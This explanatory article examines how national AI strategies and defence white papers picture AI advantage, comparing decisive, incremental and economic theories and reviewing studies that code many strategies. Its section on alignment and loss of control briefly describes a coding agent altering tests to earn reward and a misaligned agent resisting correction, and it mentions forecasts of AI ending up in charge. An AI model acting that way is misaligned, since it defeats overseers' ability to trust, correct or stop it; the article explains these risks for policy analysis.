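# How governments picture AI advantage in national AI strategies and defence white papers

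## What are national AI strategies and defence white papers?

A national AI strategy sets out what a government hopes to gain from artificial intelligence (AI) across the whole country, what it will fund and which ministries will do the work. A defence white paper is a government's public account of the threats it sees and the forces it intends to build. In 2017, Canada published what most scholars treat as the first national AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 95 countries with one by the end of 2025. Defence ministries took up AI over the same years, some in white papers and some in their own AI strategies.

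People read these texts to learn what states expect from AI, whether that is faster growth, better armed forces or outright dominance over rivals. Governments rarely write down such expectations for outsiders anywhere else. The texts differ a good deal in authority, though, and a statement about winning carries more weight in an order that binds federal agencies than in a brochure for investors.

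### The documents and their standing

An economics, science or digital ministry usually drafts the civil national AI strategy, often with a panel of professors and company executives, and the cabinet or head of government then endorses it. Its readers are research funders, universities, foreign governments and firms choosing where to invest. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), writing about military technology, distinguish hard law (formal rules with legal force) from soft law (guidelines and processes that shape behaviour without strict mandates). A civil AI strategy is nearly always soft law.

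National AI strategies vary in funding and form, as those of 2017 already showed. Canada's was a grant programme in the federal budget, with C$125 million for the research institute CIFAR to run it. China's was a plan from the State Council, the country's cabinet, instructing ministries and provincial governments. Finland's began as expert advice, in a report by a steering group that the economics minister had appointed. No general rule sets when a government must renew its strategy, but Faveri and Bhasin found that by 2025 most major economies had updated theirs or were doing so.

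Defence ministries write their own AI strategies for their services, contractors and allies. A minister can order soldiers and officials to follow the strategy, so it has more force inside the ministry than a civil strategy has over private firms. The money still has to come through the ordinary defence budget. Parts of a strategy may stay secret. The US Department of Defense, for example, wrote an AI strategy in 2018 but released only a summary, in February 2019. As with civil strategies, countries don't renew defence strategies on a common schedule.

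National strategies on AI in security and defence were still rare in October 2024, when the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*. According to the guidelines, most national AI policies left out security and defence or barely mentioned them. Only a handful had a section on the subject, and even fewer were devoted entirely to it. The UN Secretary-General had already urged member states to write national strategies on the responsible design and use of AI.

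Defence white papers are much older than national AI strategies. The name comes from Britain, where a white paper is a policy statement that the government presents to Parliament. The defence ministry normally drafts it, though France gave the job to a commission with outside experts for its 2013 edition. Legislators read it before they vote on spending, arms makers read it to anticipate orders, and foreign general staffs read it to judge the country's intentions. It has no legal force and does not authorise spending, although some governments attach a spending plan, as Australia did in 2016 with a ten-year investment programme. Japan publishes a white paper every year, while China's 2019 paper came four years after its previous one. These papers cover AI alongside many other subjects, such as shipbuilding, recruitment and alliances.

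A national security strategy sits a level higher and covers diplomacy and economic power as well as the armed forces. In the United States, Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, requires the President to send Congress such a report every year, on the same day as the budget, and a new President to send an additional one within 150 days of taking office. The U.S. Army War College's *National Security Strategy (NSS)* explains that the National Security Council typically compiles the report for the President's signature. Presidents have followed the yearly requirement loosely. Barack Obama published two editions in eight years, and Donald Trump published one in his first term. The report does not itself release any money.

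The same statute affects how much a reader can infer from the public text. Presidents have published an unclassified strategy since 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law once required both a classified and an unclassified version. In 2016 Congress voted to make the public one optional but misquoted the words it meant to replace, so the change could not take effect, and Congress corrected the error in 2019. The law now calls for a classified report, to which the President "may" add an unclassified summary. The public therefore sees only what the President's staff select.

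An executive order is a different kind of document, a signed instruction from the US President to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, and the officials who receive it have to act. A good example is the White House's June 2026 order on the security of advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks, each with a responsible body and a deadline. Two of them, on the cybersecurity of national security systems and of the Defense Department's own networks, were due within thirty days. As in most orders, the closing clauses make the tasks depend on money that Congress has appropriated and give nobody a right that a court could enforce.

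Executive orders have no renewal date and last until a president revokes them. Joe Biden signed one on safe and trustworthy AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. In a replacement order, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, Trump told three White House advisers (for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security) to write an action plan with the budget director and the heads of relevant agencies. They published *America's AI Action Plan* that July, and scholars now generally treat it as the American national strategy.

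It is not always obvious which text represents a country's position. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* places the United States in its growth-oriented cluster of strategies, based on the 2025 plan. Using the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026, which are shorter and aimed at Congress, would have put the country elsewhere on the map. The paper concludes that a strategy is written for a particular purpose at a particular moment and is not a fixed expression of national identity. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask who wrote any striking sentence and for whom.

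A strategy can matter without legal force or funding. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on technological sovereignty, describes how governments use these documents to steer institutions towards some priorities, assign roles to firms and public bodies, and make certain risks more visible than others. For example, a university that wants a grant will learn the strategy's vocabulary even if no law requires it to.

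### Counting the strategies

Canada, China and Finland published national AI strategies in 2017. The number of countries with one reached 49 by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. By then, another 30 strategies were in preparation, and governments had called for 5 more but not begun them. The European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic group also had regional strategies. On these totals, growth was fastest early on, with 46 countries adopting their first strategies in the three years after 2017 and 27 in the three years after 2022, by which time ChatGPT had made AI widely known.

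Faveri and Bhasin searched for national AI strategies from 205 countries and territories, including some outside the UN. They counted a document only if it was strictly about AI and covered the entire country. Titles did not matter, so "action plans", "strategic programs" and "policy frameworks" could all qualify. They excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI, as well as plans for one sector or one part of government.

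Defence documents fail one condition or the other. Faveri and Bhasin exclude the AI strategy of Canada's Department of National Defence by name because it covers only one department and its forces. A defence white paper or a national security strategy covers the whole country, but much of it is about other subjects. Excluding these documents is sensible for a study of civil policy, but it means that the figure of 95 gives almost no information about military ambitions. The exclusion may also help explain why few of the strategies they went on to analyse list national security as a goal. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments may keep that subject for separate security strategies.

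The totals are also approximate. In their text, Faveri and Bhasin give 95 countries with a strategy and 30 in progress, while the country list in their appendix has 93 and 32. They do not print the lists behind the earlier totals of 49 and 68, so the three totals may not use exactly the same definition. Other trackers classify some countries differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which builds on data from the consultancy Oxford Insights, describes Mexico and South Africa as still developing strategies that Faveri and Bhasin count as finished. Faveri and Bhasin could not obtain the text of the strategies for ten countries on their list, including Iran and Algeria. The figures still show that strategies have spread rapidly, but they are not precise enough to support an argument based on a difference of two or three countries.

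Stanford HAI cautions that its data record published strategies, which show what governments intend but not whether, or how well, anyone carried them out. This limitation becomes more important as more countries publish strategies. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, and Stanford HAI sees implementing them and building capable regulators as the next difficulty, especially in Africa.

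### From recognition to agents

AI changed while governments were writing these documents. In 2017 the excitement was about deep learning, in which a computer adjusts the connections in a large layered network, over millions of examples, until the network gives the right answers. Engineers typically trained each system for one job, such as recognising tumours in scans, turning speech into text or predicting which machine in a factory was about to fail. Military software picked out vehicles in drone footage, and a person then decided what to do with the results.

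Large language models (LLMs) use the same basic method on a different task. Developers train the network on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of reasoning. The resulting system can summarise a statute, translate it and write a program to search it, although nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. Google researchers published the network design behind these models, the transformer, in June 2017, after Canada's strategy and a month before China's. Hardly anyone in government noticed, and most ministers first encountered the technology after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

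Developers next built agents by connecting an LLM to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's files. An agent receives a goal, takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating this loop with little or no human help. For a planner, this is a larger change than the improvement in quality, because a recognition system of 2017 produced a label for a person to act on, while an agent can act on its own conclusions.

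### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

Legal definitions of AI are broad. US law defines it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This covers both spam filters and the most capable LLMs.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. There is no agreed test for it, so well-informed people can disagree about how close current systems are. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect and that AI companies do not all define it alike.

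American documents have required more careful reading since September 2026. On the 29th of that month, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", except in statutory texts. His stated reason was that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. But the order, as Giella quotes it, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, so in federal usage it covers even spam filters. Agencies have applied the change unevenly, and California's governor has instructed state bodies to keep the old term. Spelling helps a little to distinguish the two meanings, since the industry generally writes "superintelligence" as one word and the administration writes two, with capitals. Still, if a federal paper from late 2026 mentions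 leading the world in Super Intelligence, that is not evidence that its drafters expect machines that surpass humanity, because they may only have been following the order.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train on what they can measure, which never exactly matches the aim. For example, if they reward a coding agent whenever a program passes its tests, the agent may learn to write good programs or to alter the tests, and both can earn the same reward during training. If a weak system learns to alter the tests, the result is a nuisance that somebody fixes.

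Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen if a very capable system is misaligned, since an agent with the wrong aim has a reason to resist correction. It could also happen gradually, if a society hands over so many decisions that taking them back becomes impractical. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has tied the worry to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Giella reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of that process if nothing constrained it.

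Defence documents often use a similar-sounding phrase, "human control of weapons", which means that a person makes or supervises the decision to use force. A ministry can require an officer to approve every strike and still have no plan for a system that evades correction.

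## What would count as decisive, incremental or economic advantage?

A government that promises "leadership in AI" may expect to dictate terms to every other state, to give its air force quicker and more accurate targeting, or to raise the growth rate. Each expectation rests on a different theory of how technology turns into power, and the resulting policies can conflict. For example, a state has reason to keep its best systems to itself if it expects to dictate terms, but to sell them abroad and get every firm at home using them if it wants growth.

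### Decisive advantage

The most ambitious expectation is a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for a reading group on the book, explains the term as a lead in technology and other resources great enough for "complete world domination". Bostrom then asked whether the holder of such a lead would form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the ruler may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. Even the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 may not have been enough. One member of Grace's group argued that it would have been, and another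 replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

Most technologies spread before anyone gets that far ahead, so the case for a decisive advantage depends on AI being unusual. The supposed difference is that AI can do AI research. *Superintelligence* makes this argument, but the statistician I. J. Good first discussed an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts. Once this recursive self-improvement is under way, the number and skill of human researchers would no longer limit the pace, and each improvement would speed up the next.

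*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting forecast the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the first state or company past that threshold to turn even a small lead into one that nobody can close, and then to use AI to design weapons that disarm everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the paper discusses, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

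A lead of a few months might matter if AI speeds up research. Suppose two laboratories advance at the same speed and one is three months ahead. For years the gap amounts to three months of ordinary progress, which most customers would hardly notice. Then AI takes over the research and makes it ten times faster in any laboratory that has reached that point. In the three months before its rival gets there, the leader makes two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If research only doubles in speed, the leader makes six months of progress in that time. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how sharply progress accelerates and on whether the rival can copy the leader's work in the meantime.

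Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's notes, doubted that the jump would be large enough. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition, because their inventors gain more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea of a small company taking over, but it is weaker for a great power. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output needs only a threefold gain to equal everyone else combined, provided their output stays the same. Grace added that AI could become more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, since different owners might control different copies.

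The argument is still open. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that coding agents' role in building new AI systems may be an early stage of the feedback loop. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and others' view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues describe an opposing camp that accepts much the same forecast of rapid progress but expects the AI itself to end up in charge.

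Nuclear weapons are a separate obstacle, which the political scientist James Fearon examines in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In the past an army normally had to defeat the opposing army before it could threaten the population behind it, but a nuclear state can destroy an invader's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

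To escape this logic, a state would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces before they could be launched or stop nearly every weapon after launch. A disarming strike has to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. If a strike required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, it would succeed about 37% of the time. Planners can improve those odds with spare capacity, but the defender can add decoys. A near-perfect missile shield would push opponents towards smuggled bombs or undersea drones released near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a self-steering, nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks worry about American missile defences contributed to such projects.

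Aschenbrenner reaches the opposite conclusion. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Much of this disagreement is about time. Fearon's argument relies on the threatened state noticing and responding, but a response that takes five years is little use against a lead that matures in one. His case looks stronger for countermeasures that need no new industry, such as hiding warheads or moving them by other routes. He admits he has no answer to AI that could brainwash commanders. His argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI could help an attacker take land from a state without them.

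Writers in Lawfare argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines deterrence, the danger is grave whoever wins. Rendall and colleagues add that even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to strike in a crisis.

### Incremental advantage

Fearon still expects AI to be useful in war, for example by improving the scale, speed and accuracy of targeting with conventional weapons. He calls this "nothing particularly new in the history of military technology" compared with the nuclear revolution. This kind of advantage can win a battle or even a province, but a surviving opponent can acquire it too.

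Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, examines when rivals can catch up. He classes AI as an enabling technology that improves many other things, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than as a weapon like missiles or submarines. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, used software to sort images faster than analysts could, without changing how the air force was organised. Horowitz also expects algorithms to speed up operational planning and perhaps to make swarms of cheap drones a threat to small numbers of expensive aircraft.

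In Horowitz's account, how long the first user stays ahead depends on the cost of the technology, whether business also wants it, and how much an organisation has to change to use it well. Railways spread fast because merchants wanted them, while stealth aircraft spread slowly because they are expensive, complex and of no use to civilians. Software is cheap to copy, and running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than training it, so if armed forces can adapt commercial AI, the leader's head start will be short. But Horowitz also described a world in which the important military systems come from defence laboratories, or in which only the richest states and firms can pay for the computing power. The first mover would then keep its lead for longer, and AI could increase the advantage of those already rich.

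A country can also be the first to own a technology and still use it less well than others. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but treated it mainly as a platform for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies, which had invested less in battleships, used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval war. Machine guns helped attackers whose opponents had none, but once both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

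Horowitz limited his article to narrow AI, the single-task systems of that period. That makes it a less reliable guide to LLM agents, which are also extremely expensive to develop at the frontier. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he nevertheless kept the main conclusion and argued that AI's general-purpose character will limit first-mover advantages in most areas of application. In *The Algorithms of August* (*Foreign Policy*, 2018), his view had also led him to predict many AI arms races, some involving violent groups as well as states, instead of a single one between the United States and China.

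### Economic advantage

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies the idea of a general-purpose technology to the rise and fall of great powers. His 2024 book opposes leading-sector theory, the view that a country rises by being first to dominate a few new industries and collecting the profits. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, Ding argues that long-run growth, and with it a country's rank, depends on how widely firms across the economy adopt the technology.

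Electricity shows why this takes so long. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got their large productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had replaced the central steam engine with separate motors and rearranged the work around them. Ding argues that Germany's lead in chemicals mattered less at that time than the American ability to spread machine production through many trades, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. For AI, the theory implies that small manufacturers, hospitals and technical colleges deserve more attention than the laboratory with the best model.

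The resulting advantage builds up gradually. If two economies start at the same size and better use of AI makes one grow 1.5 percentage points faster every year, the faster one will be roughly 16% larger after ten years (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16), 45% larger after 25 (1.015²⁵ ≈ 1.45) and twice as large after about 47. If the slower country learns the same methods after five years and then grows equally fast, the lead stops growing at about 8%.

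This example has no threshold like the one in the intelligence-explosion argument. A country that is 15% ahead has nearly the same advantage as one that is 16% ahead, and the country behind is still getting richer. A three-month gap between the two laboratories matters very little before the threshold but may be decisive after it. A government that believes in the threshold can therefore rationally sacrifice a great deal to reach it slightly earlier, while one that expects steady compounding should care more about the next 25 years of adoption than about who releases the best model this spring.

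Whether growth can be turned into power is a separate question. Horowitz holds that no country keeps military superiority for long without the economy to support it. Fearon argues, in effect, that even massive growth gives a state no meaningful ability to conquer a nuclear-armed one, as the American failure to coerce North Korea suggests. Both can be right, since a 45% lead would pay for more ships and aid and bring more influence over trade rules, but would not make it possible to conquer North Korea.

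### Markers in a text

These theories differ most clearly on what happens to the country in second place. It may lose for good, catch up, or grow a little more slowly. Readers can usually tell which outcome a sentence in a strategy implies from certain kinds of wording.

| Expected advantage | Wording that points to it | Wording that is easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | One winner takes all; a lead that rivals can never close; a moment after which it is too late | "Race", "leadership" or "superiority" with no hint that the result is final |
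| Incremental | Comparisons with present practice, such as faster decisions, more accurate targeting, lower cost or fewer soldiers at risk | "Revolutionary" or "transformative" in front of an ordinary improvement |
| Economic | Figures for GDP or productivity; targets for the share of firms using AI; jobs, exports and market share | "Prosperity" as a ceremonial closing word |

Vladimir Putin supplied the standard example of winner-takes-all language in September 2017, when he predicted that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". France's defence review of the same year is harder to classify. As Horowitz reports, it called AI critical to keeping "operational superiority". A country can lose superiority that it has to work to keep, so the phrase fits an incremental advantage better than a decisive one. "First mover advantage", which appears in China's 2017 plan, is ambiguous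 without its context, because a first mover may stay ahead for six months or for a century.

"Dominance" is the most confusing term. For Amadori and colleagues it means overwhelming power over every other actor, while in business a dominant firm may only have a large market share. The word "economic" can also hide a disagreement, because it covers targets that fit different theories. A target for exports of chips and models fits leading-sector theory, while a target for the number of small firms using AI fits Ding's theory. Only the second measures how widely AI is used, which Ding thinks decides the outcome.

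### Coding one sentence

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the White House's AI policy website, AI.Gov, summarises the American plan in a short paragraph. The paragraph's central claim is that "[w]hoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain broad economic and security benefits. "Ecosystem" here presumably means the firms, developers, models, chips and customers that depend on one another.

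One careful reader codes the sentence as a claim of decisive advantage. "Whoever" implies a single winner, as it did in Putin's remark, and "the global standards" suggests one set of rules for everyone. The White House also used the future tense without "may" or "could". The surrounding sentences support this reading, since it opens the paragraph with a race for "global dominance" in AI and goes on to promise that "our Nation will win".

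Another careful reader codes the White House's statement as economic. The lead it describes is one of size, which brings a commercial advantage. When most developers build for one country's chips and models, foreign firms adopt the same formats so that their products will work together, and the companies behind those formats gain customers. The reward is "broad economic and security benefits", which falls far short of world domination. The White House did not write that other countries get nothing, or that the standards will last. Standards do lose their value. European companies did very well out of GSM, the mobile telephone standard that spread worldwide in the 1990s, but later lost most of the handset market to American and Asian makers.

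The second reader can find more support lower on the same page, which lists a July 2025 executive order on exporting the American "AI technology stack". Selling the technology to others makes much more sense if the aim is to have the world build on American products than if the aim is a lead that nobody else can share.

The economic code fits this sentence better, with its race framing recorded separately. A sentence can contain both, because race framing describes the contest and an economic mechanism describes how the winner gains. The decisive reading is understandable, because markets with strong compatibility effects sometimes tip towards one supplier, and a reader who expects AI to tip permanently will see a threshold rather than a gain in market share. An added phrase such as "for good" would make the decisive code the right one. The promised security benefits remain uncoded because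 it is unclear from the sentence whether they amount to better cyber defence or something much larger.

### All three in one document

A single strategy can contain all of these expectations. The president's or minister's foreword may describe a contest that will shape the century, the defence ministry's chapter may promise quicker analysis of satellite images, and the economics ministry may add a target for the share of companies using AI. Different officials often write these parts for different readers. A government may also connect the expectations deliberately, reasoning that growth will pay for the armed forces and that AI will make those forces somewhat better, with a small chance of a decisive breakthrough.

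Some combinations are harder to reconcile. If a government expected an irreversible result within three years, a 2035 target for AI use among small firms would be an odd priority, unless the drafters had added it to please voters or a ministry. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the foreword, but it does not by itself show what the government believes.

A reader who gives the whole document one label has to decide which part matters most. Coding each sentence separately avoids that choice, but then thirty sentences on farm productivity outweigh one by the head of government about dominating the world. Coders therefore also need to record who wrote each sentence and whether an order or a budget goes with it.

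## What do studies of many national strategies find?

Some researchers compare national strategies by checking every document against a list of themes, while others study how governments tell the story of AI in a smaller number of texts. Both groups find that governments mostly expect AI to bring research, skills and industrial growth, and often describe these gains as prizes in a contest. None of the studies described here directly examined whether governments expect the contest to have a final winner, so they provide only indirect evidence about decisive advantage.

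### Seventy-four strategies coded by hand

Faveri and Bhasin analysed 74 national strategies. They first grouped the recurring ideas into codes under three headings: goals (what the government wants), approaches (how it plans to achieve its goals) and principles (the values it promises to respect). They then reread every strategy and marked each code as present or absent, so a theme that fills a chapter counts the same as one that appears in a single sentence.

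| Code | Type | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 | 92% |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 | 82% |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 20% |

The common goals are economic or support later economic gains. Under "build capacity", 56 strategies mention research and development and 49 mention skills. Canada's 2022 update promises higher productivity through excellent research, and Italy's 2024 strategy stresses industrial competitiveness. Bangladesh and Israel expect automation to improve public services and free workers for more valuable tasks.

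The counts do not show which economic theory governments hold. Nearly all the strategies support research, but the research code is too broad to show that governments prioritise invention, which Ding thinks matters less than wide adoption. Faveri and Bhasin illustrate the code with Spain's 2024 strategy, where the supporting passages include training grants for AI and digital technologies. Such grants may train either laboratory scientists or technicians who install software in small factories.

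Ethics is nearly as common a theme as research, but the commitments are weaker. Fewer than 35 strategies include respect for human dignity, or diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", where a government adopts ethical language without measures to back it up. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) found a similar imbalance. The most coherent strategies tied competitiveness goals closely to innovation funding, while ethical goals often lacked matching regulation. The paper gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies, so its result is weak support.

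Faveri and Bhasin also describe governments as converging faster after 2020. The evidence for this trend is thin, because they plotted the number of strategies with each code in each year, and the yearly total varies widely, with 18 strategies in 2019 and 5 in 2022. They decided against percentages because 2017 had only three strategies, so a code could easily score 0% or 100%. The table is also a limited guide to current thinking. Governments published 51 of the 74 strategies in 2022 or earlier, so most of the sample reflects expectations formed before LLMs became widely known.

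### What "leader" means

The code for the goal of becoming an AI leader, which applies to 59 strategies, covers aims much more modest than supremacy. Its sub-codes include regional leadership, responsible development, sustainability and international cooperation. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub. Finland wanted to be one of the frontrunners among countries that *apply* AI, a group that can include many countries. According to the Singaporean Civil Service College's *Strategising AI at the National Level*, Britain's 2021 strategy set out to make the public sector an exemplar in AI procurement and ethics.

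A leader in this sense needs followers, customers or imitators and can lose its place next year, so leadership is far from a decisive advantage. The codebook has a separate entry for remaining competitive but none for a lead that others can never close. Under this scheme, an American promise of "global dominance" and Kenya's regional hub would both receive a 1. Readers therefore cannot use the figure of 59 to estimate how many governments expect a decisive advantage, but it does show that leadership language is far too common to be evidence of that expectation on its own.

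The codebook also has no entry for AGI, alignment or loss of control. Faveri and Bhasin drew their codes from the texts, so the omission suggests that these subjects were not prominent in the strategies they read. The subjects may still have appeared, because a passing reference could have been coded under "safe and responsible AI" or "addresses safety and ethical risks". Other researchers have searched official documents for AGI by keyword, which is a better way to find out whether the documents mention it.

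### Clusters that do not match the blocs

Commentators often sort AI policy into an American model led by innovation, a European one led by regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers tested this division on 56 countries in an article for LSE Business Review. They scored each country's most recent flagship strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring did not depend on particular keywords, so governments that used different vocabulary could score alike. They then used a clustering procedure to group countries with similar profiles.

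| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Ireland, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Mexico |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Argentina, Peru |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

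European Union members fall into different clusters, and the countries grouped most closely with China include two of its main Asian rivals, India and Japan. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the three models are a poor guide to what governments emphasise, which is convincing for the themes they measured. The grouping also suggests that a country's geopolitical position has little influence on the civil AI programme it publishes, since India and Japan can distrust China and still want AI for much the same purposes.

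However, none of the eight themes covers defence, national security or international rivalry. A government that wanted growth in order to dominate the world could have the same profile as one that wanted it to pay for pensions. The United States shares a cluster with Bangladesh because both governments write heavily about growth, climate and data, and the method could not detect the American talk of winning a race. The clusters therefore describe the mix of policies in a strategy but don't show what kind of advantage the government expects from them.

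Antoine and Chalmers also draw a map with two axes. One axis sets ethics and regulation against growth and innovation. The other measures how much a text stresses delivery, which again includes growth and innovation. A lot of growth language therefore moves a strategy along both axes, so distances on the map partly reflect how they defined the axes. The clusters avoid this problem because they use all eight themes separately.

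*A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), an earlier study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, grouped 34 countries by how much their strategies cover in six areas: data, algorithms, governance, capacity, industries and public services. Each area had a checklist, which for algorithms was ethics, bias, transparency and trust. The study recorded which items each government discussed and rated the country high, medium or low in each area, according to the typical profile it most resembled. The United States was high in all six areas and Canada low in all six. Only three pairs of countries had identical ratings: Belgium and Britain, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

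A low rating may reflect the type of document more than the country. Denford and colleagues speculated that countries whose strategies included little on data management, such as Canada, were less mature in AI. But Canada's first strategy, which was also the first national AI strategy of any country, was a research grant programme, so it had little reason to cover courts, tourism or data exchange.

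The two clustering studies sometimes classify the same country differently. Denford and colleagues rated India high on all four items for algorithms, including ethics, but Antoine and Chalmers put it in a group without a strong lean towards ethics and regulation. Both results can be correct, because Denford and colleagues used a checklist of whether a subject occurs, while Antoine and Chalmers measured its weight against other subjects. The two teams may also have read different Indian documents. Sweden and the United Arab Emirates are identical in the Brookings study but fall into different clusters in Antoine and Chalmers.

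Findings about defence depend heavily on the checklist used. Denford and colleagues found that no government planned AI for defence as an *industry*. They doubted that this reflected real priorities, since the Department of Defense accounted for about 85% of US federal AI spending in 2022. Defence was also on their list of public services, and the countries rated high there, including the United States, Australia and Spain, did cover it. The industry result alone would suggest that the strategies ignored the armed forces. Even with both results, a civil strategy is a poor guide to where a government's AI money goes.

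Denford and colleagues also compared their clusters with the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries based on 111 indicators. Countries whose strategies gave little attention to public services tended to score lower on research, development and commercial activity. They took this as a sign that governments should lead in adopting AI. The causation could equally run the other way, because countries with strong research and active start-ups may write fuller strategies. The index also scores governments on their national strategies, which explains part of the agreement.

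### The story governments tell

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) studied how governments argue for AI, which a count of themes does not show. They read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, and looked for imaginaries. This term from the social study of technology means shared and publicly performed pictures of a desirable future that a technology will bring.

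Bareis and Katzenbach found nearly the same argument in all four countries they studied. Governments first present AI as an unstoppable force that will change everything, either because it is unprecedented or because it follows earlier industrial revolutions. They then bring in foreign competition and say that prosperity and security depend on keeping up. Finally, they describe the outcome as uncertain, with great hopes and serious dangers, and present national leadership as the answer. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the end of this argument fits badly with its beginning, because leaders have little to decide if AI will transform society whatever anyone does. The combination is politically useful, because it makes the policy seem necessary while letting the government take credit for steering the technology.

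Governments describe different futures with AI. German ministers connected AI with manufacturing and with constitutional values such as self-determination. In France, President Emmanuel Macron offered a humanist vision and warned against an "Orwellian" use of technology for control. The Trump administration promised to empower American workers by removing barriers to business, and the Chinese leadership wanted AI to help it forecast social unrest and maintain stability. The Chinese aim is hard to classify as a decisive, incremental or economic advantage because it concerns a government's control over its own society rather than its position against rivals.

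Several democratic countries also present AI in their national strategies as a remedy for some of the difficulties of democratic government. They recognise citizens' rights over their personal data but also expect citizens to share those data for the common good. A codebook that focuses on leadership, capacity and competitiveness would mostly miss the hope that AI can help democracy, although that hope may matter a great deal to a government that is losing public trust.

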